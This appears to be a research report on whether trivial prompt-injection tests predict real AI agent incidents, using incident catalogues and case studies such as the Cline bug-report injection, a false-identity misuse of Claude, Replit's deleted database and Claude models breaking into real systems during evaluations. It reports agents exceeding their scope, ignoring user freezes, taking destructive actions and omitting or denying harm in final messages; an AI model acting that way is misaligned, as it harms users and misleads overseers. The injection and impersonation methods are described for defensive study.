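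The study should also include a training experiment, because a careful developer might improve both kinds of behaviour for unrelated reasons. Researchers could train some copies of several open-weight models only on harmless rewordings and other copies only on attacks. If training on harmless rewordings also made the agents much harder to hijack, that would be evidence against the separate-skill hypothesis. It would be evidence against the common-cause hypothesis if each kind of training improved only the score on its own test, even if the two scores had correlated across the 40 models.

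## What do records of deployment incidents show?

Incident records show which failures have caused losses in practice, so they offer another way to look for a link between failures under attack and failures in ordinary work. In one recent catalogue, 86% of the incidents that did real harm had no attacker, compared with 42% in another. A test made up of trivial attacks would have missed much of the harm in both catalogues.

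### Real harm and demonstrations

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a project that collects public reports of agent incidents and rebuilds them as experiments. Its catalogue covers 199 incidents that became public between January 2025 and October 2026. In each one, an agent chose an action that caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal.

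*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger collection of 487 records from 2022 to September 2026. In 336 of them, a generative AI system took the action itself. The others include accidents with physical machines, attacks on AI systems, and cases where a person acted on an AI's output.

Both catalogues include demonstrations as well as incidents that caused harm. If a researcher makes an office assistant leak a test file, the weakness is real but no customer has lost anything. The table separates the two. The last two figures for the registry are sums of its published counts.

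| | ROGUE-AI | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in which an agent acted | 199 | 336 |
| Caused real harm | 72 (36%) | 81 (24%) |
| Of those, no attacker | 62 (86%) | 34 (42%) |
| Of those, an attacker or possible attacker | 10 (14%) | 47 (58%) |

Most prompt injections recorded in ROGUE-AI were researchers' demonstrations, and few did real harm. Instructions from untrusted sources are the largest root cause, with 82 of the 199 incidents (41%). But 89 of the 199 were researchers' demonstrations on shipped products, and 76 of those 89 were prompt injections. Of the 72 incidents that did real harm, only 2 were prompt injections. The other 38 incidents came from developers' own tests (28) and attack campaigns in threat reports (10). The registry has a similar pattern. Vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations make up 242 of its 336 records but only 3 of the 81 with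 real harm.

In most of ROGUE-AI's 72 harmful incidents, the agent made a mistake during ordinary work. In 23, it acted on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy. In 21, it took a drastic step that would normally need approval. It went beyond its task in 10 and broke an explicit rule from its user in 7. The most common harm was data loss, which occurred in 32 incidents.

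### How far to trust the labels

Language models assigned most of the causes in ROGUE-AI. An AI agent first compared each report with the most detailed source it could open, such as the company's own account, which led to corrections in 76 of the 253 collected reports. Two models from different companies then labelled each incident independently. If a report named several causes, they chose the one closest to the agent's decision. A third model settled disagreements, and a person decided the 22 labels on which all three models differed.

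One of the researchers read 30 incidents chosen at random and agreed with the final labels for all of them. In a stricter check, the third model relabelled the 72 harmful incidents without seeing the earlier answers. Its answers matched the earlier ones on whether there was an attacker in 66 incidents and on the root cause in 55.

Agreement on 66 out of 72 is less impressive than it looks. Since most of these incidents had no attacker, two labellers who guessed in the same proportions would agree about three quarters of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

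kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.68 for the attacker label, which is decent but leaves room for error. Even if all six disputed incidents had an attacker, 56 of the 72 incidents (78%) would still have had none.

The gap between 86% and 42% probably comes from what the catalogues include, since labelling errors of that size can't explain it. The ROGUE-AI team left out incidents in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted, while the registry has a category for misuse. The registry also covers earlier years and depends heavily on a few sources. One research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and dropping the ten largest sources raises the share with real harm from 24% to 40%. Kumar, HN and colleagues disclose that their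 employer sells security products for agents, which could have influenced what they collected and how they coded it.

### How much harm could an attack test have covered?

Testing agents with trivial attacks before deployment directly covers only incidents caused by an attacker. Even if every agent in these catalogues had been tested this way, the tests would have directly covered at most 14% of the harmful incidents in ROGUE-AI and 58% in the registry. These percentages weight all incidents equally, so a campaign with thousands of victims counts the same as one lost inbox.

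The true share is probably well below those limits, because attackers also use other methods. Eight of ROGUE-AI's ten harmful attacks were not prompt injections. Across its whole catalogue, 21 incidents involved a malicious component, such as an add-on the user had installed in good faith. A test that plants instructions in emails doesn't cover such attacks.

But the records may also be missing attacks. People notice a deleted database quickly and may complain about it in public, whereas a successful injection can copy a file without leaving a visible sign. The agent may not mention it either. In ROGUE-AI's experiments, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message left out or denied the harm in 77 of its 136 harmful runs. Companies can also keep accidents quiet, though, and nobody knows which kind of incident goes unreported more often.

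Better reports would help settle this. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning or browsing history. Without this material, an investigator may be unable to tell whether an agent misinterpreted its user's instructions or followed someone else's. They recommend that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and give these to investigators on request.

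Attack tests might still help predict accidents they don't cover, if the same weakness makes agents both easy to hijack and prone to mishandling live data. The ROGUE-AI experiments are a first, small check of this.

### Rebuilding the incidents

Wang, Alam and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Each one places an agent in a simulated workplace containing the hazard that a report blamed, and nearly all have a matched control without that hazard. In one pair, the agent fixes a bug and runs the project's tests. The tests wipe the live database in the first version and use a temporary one in the control. The effect of the hazard is

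share of runs with harm when the hazard is present − share of runs with harm when it is absent.

A program decides whether harm occurred by checking the final files, accounts and messages.

Five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of the runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of the control runs. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of runs on the 63 replications it completed, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five on the same replications.

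The team also reports that it reproduced the harm in 89% of the 108 replications, but this is weaker evidence about current models. The five models caused the harm at least once in 57 replications. Another 23 needed older or weaker models, and 16 reproduced it only after changes such as giving the agent more turns.

The table shows how often each model caused harm when the hazard was present.

| Model | No attacker | Planted instructions | Malicious components |
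|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 67% |

All five models caused more harm without an attacker than with planted instructions, though the difference was only one point for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Malicious components caused the most harm on every model, so these results don't show that attackers matter less than accidents.

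Twelve of the replications rebuilt published injection exploits against real products, and the five models caused harm in 2 of 180 runs. When the team reran eight of the exploits in later rounds, five worked on the older GPT-4.1 mini, and between none and four worked on each newer model. This fits the view that developers can at least partly protect models against known exploits.

The table also allows a rough test of the common-cause idea. The five models' rankings by harm from planted instructions and by harm without an attacker have a rank correlation of 0.6. Random orders of five models agree at least that well about 17% of the time, so this is very weak evidence of a link. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the clearest exception to it, causing no harm in 138 runs with planted instructions but causing harm in 26% of the runs without an attacker.

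Harm depended much more on the situation than on the choice of model. Differences between replications accounted for 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models accounted for 2%. A company may therefore learn more by looking for places where its agent could reach live data than by comparing attack scores of similar models.

Many of the agents didn't recognise the hazard. The researchers examined 164 harmful runs by two models. In 64 of them, the agent had already seen evidence of the hazard, but in none of those 64 did it name the danger before acting. The researchers then added warnings to the replications that each model failed most often, where harm occurred in 85% to 98% of runs. A note that stated the hazard and its consequence cut the rate to 1 run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the others. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard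 left the rate at 83% to 98%. Filters against prompt injection wouldn't have helped in the accidents, since these involved no planted instructions.

The researchers put a known hazard in the agent's way every time, so these percentages don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. Two commercial coding products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, were tested on ten of the replications. Each caused harm in 3 of 30 runs, and all six harmful runs were on the same replication.

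### Failures that attack tests don't look for

Kumar, HN and colleagues compared their records with InjecAgent, a benchmark that plants instructions in the results of tool calls. Its 1,054 cases cover three of the registry's twelve kinds of target: office assistants, browser agents and coding agents. Every InjecAgent case has an attacker, but the full registry includes 92 failures without one, some of them accidents with physical machines. Of those 92 failures, 87 did real harm.

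InjecAgent was designed to test injections, so the gap is a problem only when a company treats a good injection score as a general safety check. Other benchmarks have the same gap. Wang, Alam and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' review of 40 agent safety benchmarks, which found that most of them test risks from outside the agent.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases of a different kind of failure, in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own evaluations and 24 in public documents, and companies supplied two anonymously. METR believes most of the 24 public cases happened in real use. Tests of whether outsiders can trick an agent aren't designed to find agents that knowingly exceed their instructions.

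*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 incidents in two public databases from the user's perspective. It defines agents broadly, and in 453 of the incidents the user was involved in every step, as with an ordinary chatbot. It sorts the failures into 12 overlapping types. In the most common type, with 261 incidents, the system went beyond what the user thought they had asked for. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people.

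In another 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no chance to stop it in time, and 54 of those involved agents working largely on their own. Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that the same model can fail differently depending on how much it does before a person gets involved. Testing attacks on the model alone would not reveal that a product has no undo function.

### Why counts are not failure rates

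ROGUE-AI contains 63 incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59, while those without rose from 13 to 77. Incidents without an attacker therefore became about seven times as frequent per month. It would be a mistake to conclude that agents have become seven times as careless, because

recorded incidents = tasks that agents carry out × share that cause harm × share of those that become public × share of those that collectors find.

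The catalogues don't record how many tasks agents carried out, so a rise in incidents doesn't show that the failure rate rose. If agents carried out five times as many tasks in 2026, and the share of failures that became public rose by 40%, the incident count would rise sevenfold even if the failure rate stayed the same. If use had grown twentyfold and reporting had stayed the same, a sevenfold rise would mean that the failure rate had fallen.

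Some of the rise may come from developers disclosing more. Of the 90 incidents without an attacker, 62 did real harm, one was a researcher's demonstration, and nearly all the other 27 must have come from developers' own tests. A company that starts publishing such tests adds to the count even if its agents haven't changed. The number of incidents with an attacker depends on how many people are looking for flaws, since 88 of those 109 incidents were demonstrations.

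Openness also distorts comparisons between companies. Anthropic's products appear in 53 of ROGUE-AI's incidents and OpenAI's in 50, more than any other developer's. The researchers attribute this to the size and openness of each company's user base. The totals also include incidents from the companies' own tests. On METR's list, 21 of the 24 public cases come from Anthropic's system cards.

*The CASE Framework* (2026), another catalogue, shows the opposite trend. Of its 62 incidents, 37 are from 2025 and 11 are from the first seven months of 2026, so its monthly rate fell by about half. The unit of counting also varies. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry in an incident monitor, but it concerns a study of nearly 700 cases.

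Searches of these databases also miss relevant incidents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in their study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the relevant ones in the databases.

Other incidents are in neither database. Among incidents with "agent" in the title, one database had 20 and the other had 16, with only 6 in both. If the databases were compiled independently, the total would be about 20 × 16 / 6, or 53, of which 30 were in at least one database. This rough estimate is too low if well-known incidents tend to reach both databases, and too high if some incidents have different titles in each.

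Tests can measure how often failures occur, but only under the test's conditions. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found actions outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. The institute had deliberately given the seven models internet access and switched off their developers' cybersecurity filters. One model, Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions. The 8% rate therefore can't be applied to an office agent with its filters on.

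### How often do agents meet planted instructions?

Researchers can calculate a rate for injections on public web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for typical injection phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million addresses.

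Site operators had planted about 81% of these injections on their own sites. Common aims included protecting content from AI systems and identifying automated visitors. Across these results and those from two other search services, 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases, so most of the injections were trivial attacks built from widely reused tricks.

The attacks seldom worked. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest success rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the models received the page with its structure intact, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

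An agent that read 100 randomly chosen pages from that archive each day would encounter an injection about once every three and a half years. If it obeyed 1% of them, it would obey one roughly every 340 years. A million such agents would together obey about 2,900 injections a year, many of them harmless. Incidents can therefore happen every day even when the risk to each user is tiny.

Real agents don't pick pages at random, however, and an attacker can place instructions where a particular agent is likely to look. The search also missed injections with unusual wording and didn't cover private channels such as email.

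Google searched several versions of the same archive and reported in April 2026 that the injections it found were mostly unsophisticated. Many were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or efforts to keep AI systems away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but most of these looked like individual experiments. Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published.

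The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish how many pages were in the group, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or several thousand. The archive also leaves out most social media. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. Prompt injection accounts for a small share of past harm, but that may be partly because few people have seriously tried it, so its past share is a poor guide to the risk for an agent that can spend money.

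## Would a trivial test have warned of the worst incidents?

Individual cases can sometimes show whether a trivial test would have caught a failure before it did harm, which counts of incidents can't. Of the five serious cases below, a trivial attack would clearly have exposed the weakness in only one, the coding tool Cline. It might have given some warning of the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. It would probably have missed the two cases that had no attacker, and too little is public about the Binance theft to tell.

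For each case, we ask whether there was an attacker and how much effort the trick took. We also ask whether anyone knew of the weakness or could have tested for it, which permission let it cause harm, and what fixed it.

### A bug report that hijacked Cline's helper

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations. On December 21, 2025, its developers added a second agent, built on Claude, to sort bug reports on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the sorting agent could run commands.

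In *Clinejection* (2026), security researcher Adnan Khan explains that an instruction planted in a report's title could take over the agent and give an attacker a route to the credentials Cline used to publish its software. When Khan tested the injection on a copy of the project, the agent followed the planted instruction every time. The injection was a trivial attack. The later steps took more skill, though a public tool automated much of the work and a security company had already described the same kind of misconfiguration.

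Khan reported the problem on January 1, 2026, and tried to reach the company three more times. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026). The company then tried to replace its publishing credentials but deleted the wrong one. On February 17, someone used the surviving credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. The altered version stayed available for about eight hours. It was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

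The confirmed harm is small. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that Cline found no evidence of exposed user data. The case is serious because the intruder could have published malicious code instead. It is not certain that the intruder got the credential through the bug-sorting agent. Khan presumes so, while the newsletter *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* treats it as established.

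The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, so a buyer who relied on that ranking would still have been exposed. The two results are compatible because the Arena's 0.5% success rate averages over many people's attempts, most of them poor, while Khan needed only one request that worked. His looked like a routine step in setting up the job. The useful test was of the whole system, with its actual permissions.

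### Spies who posed as security testers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks by Claude's own users. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a Chinese state-sponsored group convinced Claude that the group was a security company running defensive tests. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work by itself. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

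The false identity took almost no effort, although the rest of the campaign must have taken far more. Jailbreaks often use false claims of authority, so Anthropic could have tested this one beforehand.

It is less clear what a failed test would have meant. Genuine security testers make the same requests truthfully, and a model usually can't check who is typing. Compliance could therefore be a defect or a useful service, as in the later dispute over Fable 5. The result also might not have distinguished Claude from other models. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports Anthropic's warning that attackers could exploit other models of similar ability in the same way. If most capable models would have failed, the test couldn't have shown which one spies would use.

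Advice about limiting an agent's permissions wouldn't have helped the victims, because the attackers deployed the agent and chose what it could reach. Anthropic banned the accounts, told the affected organisations and added filters to detect similar misuse. That ended this campaign, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations by other people, some of them cyberattacks, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

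### One step of many in the Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) gives the company's account of the five months before the theft. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they offered another engineer a fake job and sent him a coding test that contained malware.

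On October 20, the attackers used this second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. They took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to other currencies.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element in the Binance hack was the victim's own AI tool. The other steps included a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," he said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal's company sells a system for spotting suspicious activity in video calls, so it stands to benefit from concern about fake interviews, but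 the sequence of events supports his reading.

Neither Constantin nor Segal explains how the attackers got the AI tool to help them. They may have planted instructions in something it read, or jailbroken it. Testing the tool with a trivial attack might have exposed either weakness. But they may instead have typed ordinary requests from the engineer's computer. In that case, the tool was working normally, and making it harder to trick would not have stopped them.

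Binance could have checked for the danger without attacking the tool, by asking what someone in control of one engineer's computer could reach through it. Its repairs also dealt with access. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* that the company rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials connected with the affected engineers. Segal mainly recommends running strangers' code only on a disposable virtual machine, which would have contained the fake coding test even if the engineer suspected nothing.

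### Replit's deleted database and a $31.43 purchase

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of the company SaaStr without anyone having attacked the agent. The user had imposed a freeze on changes and had told the agent many times to do nothing without permission.

According to the public report, the incident happened because the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt this incident, among others, and current models wiped the live records in about half of the runs. When the project's tests used a temporary database instead, the records survived all 15 runs.

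A trial run with a shared database would have been far more useful than a jailbreak or a planted instruction, because Replit's 2025 agent hadn't obeyed an outsider or helped with anything forbidden. If an agent deletes the records half the time, three independent runs have a seven-in-eight chance of revealing the danger. That estimate applies to Replit's agent only if it behaved like the newer models, which nobody has shown. A programmer could also have found the hazard by checking whether the agent had the password to the live database.

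The agent had to remember and apply the user's repeated warnings, whereas an approval step built into the software doesn't depend on the agent doing so. When Wang, Alam and colleagues tested defences taken from the incident reports, the five models caused no harm where a user had to confirm the action.

OpenAI's Operator agent failed in a similar way when it made a $31.43 purchase its user had not authorised. Both agents took a consequential step without permission, and the losses differed because Operator was spending a small sum while Replit's agent could erase a company's records. The purchase was probably a better warning of accidents like Replit's than a successful jailbreak would have been. But it involved a different company's product, so it was a reason to be careful with agents in general rather than with Replit's in particular.

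### Claude models that broke into real systems

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. A longer assessment in September added a fourth incident. In each incident, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. The models were also running without the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

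Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies inspecting new packages. The model then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter that company's live database. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

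Nobody had tricked the models, and their results on attack tests gave little reason to expect this. Mythos 5 had done very well against prompt injections, and FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for its better-protected twin, Fable 5.

A short test of whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system might also have been reassuring. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its commands, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real only three times. It usually dismissed such evidence as part of an elaborate simulation.

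Another experiment suggests why brief tests can mislead. Anthropic replayed the run from points near the harmful actions and added a reminder to leave alone any system not named in the task.

| Steps between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A tester who stated the rule and immediately checked whether the model obeyed it would have seen the 90% figure, but the real runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

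Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. But it had seen milder versions of the same faults. Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to a computer to search for users' credentials, and Fable 5 had reasoned its way to fixing prices in a simulated business. These failures resembled the later ones much more closely than a jailbreak did.

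After the incidents, Anthropic built the missing test. On it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did this only after correctly describing the setting as simulated, so their rates on real systems could be lower.

Internet access allowed the faults to cause harm, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It has since hardened its test environments, added monitoring and set requirements for outside partners. Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. These are Anthropic's assessments of its own models, and the company has given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

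### What the cases have in common

| Case | Attacker and trick | Known or testable beforehand? | Permission that led to harm | What fixed it | Would a trivial attack have warned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Yes: one planted instruction, then harder steps | Known for 47 days | Running commands, with a route to publishing credentials | Removing the agent and, later, revoking the right credential | Yes |
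| Espionage campaign | Yes: a false identity, then a large operation | The trick was testable | Tools and targets chosen by the attackers | Banned accounts and new filters | Partly |
| Binance | Yes: months of deception | Unknown for the AI tool | A route from one engineer's computer to wallet systems | Rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials | Unknown |
| Replit | No | Testable with a shared database | Access to live data | A separate database, in the rebuilt version | No |
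| Claude intrusions | No | Testable, but Anthropic had no such test | Accidental internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Probably not |

In every case except the espionage campaign, someone could have found a dangerous permission by inspecting the system's settings, without running the model. A permission review shares a weakness with an attack test, though it seems to give better warning in these cases. Both would flag many companies that never come to harm, because many give their agents too much access without suffering for it.

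### The effect of hindsight

In hindsight, one cause can look obvious even when an attack took several steps. Landymore's headline, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026), attributes the hack to the use of AI to write code. The first engineer did click on a malicious advertisement while looking for an AI coding tool. But Binance caught that infection, and the attackers still had to deceive a second engineer and take over two more developers' systems.

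Some reports of AI incidents are entirely wrong. Wang, Alam and colleagues mention a headline that blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television programme, but the broadcaster's investigation blamed human error. Careful accounts can also change. In July, Anthropic described its models' intrusions as closer to operational failures, in which the models apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September, the company thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and regretted making such strong claims about it.

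Anthropic measured the 80% rate for Mythos 5 after the incident, when it knew exactly which situation to recreate. The result is useful for comparing later models, but it doesn't show that a tester in the spring would have thought of the same exercise. It is fairer to count only warnings that someone recorded before the harm. Khan's report to Cline clearly counts, because it named the system, the weakness and the likely result 47 days in advance. The milder faults in Anthropic's earlier models also count, although they were much less specific.

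Luck affects which failures become famous. The intruder in the Cline incident chose to install a legitimate program. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack, but continued in most of the company's replays of the run. A list of the worst incidents would leave out many failures like these, even though the underlying weaknesses were as bad as those that led to disaster.

### The missing comparison group

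The five cases show what went wrong in systems that caused trouble, but not how many other systems had the same weaknesses and never caused any.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 500 software projects had given a bug-sorting agent the same access as Cline's, and one of them suffered an unauthorised release within a year. Khan's test would have flagged all 500, but only 0.2% of them would have had an incident that year. The test would have been a poor predictor even if projects without such an agent had no releases of this kind and the weakness was necessary for the one that occurred. Fixing the weakness could still be sensible, because Khan described the necessary changes as minor and a malicious release could have reached millions of developers.

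The closest we have to a comparison group in these cases is Anthropic's search for further intrusions. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. It later searched roughly 481 million records of many kinds and found no other incidents as severe as the four already known.

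The one in 23,500 and the 80% are compatible because Mythos 5 usually behaved badly in the recreated situation, but that situation seems to have been very rare. Anthropic hasn't published how many of the other runs combined a real connection with a task that had no permitted solution, so we can't calculate how often models behaved well in the same situation.

Researchers could build a better comparison group for cases like Cline's. Many open-source projects publish the files that set an agent's permissions, along with a dated history of every change. Researchers could list all the projects whose agents read strangers' text and could run commands on a given day, match them with similar projects whose agents could only read, and follow both groups for a year. They could test private copies of each system, as Khan did, and warn the maintainers of any that failed. Those warnings would prevent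 some of the incidents being counted, so the researchers would also need to record which projects made repairs and when. Liu and colleagues did something similar for company networks when they forecast breaches.
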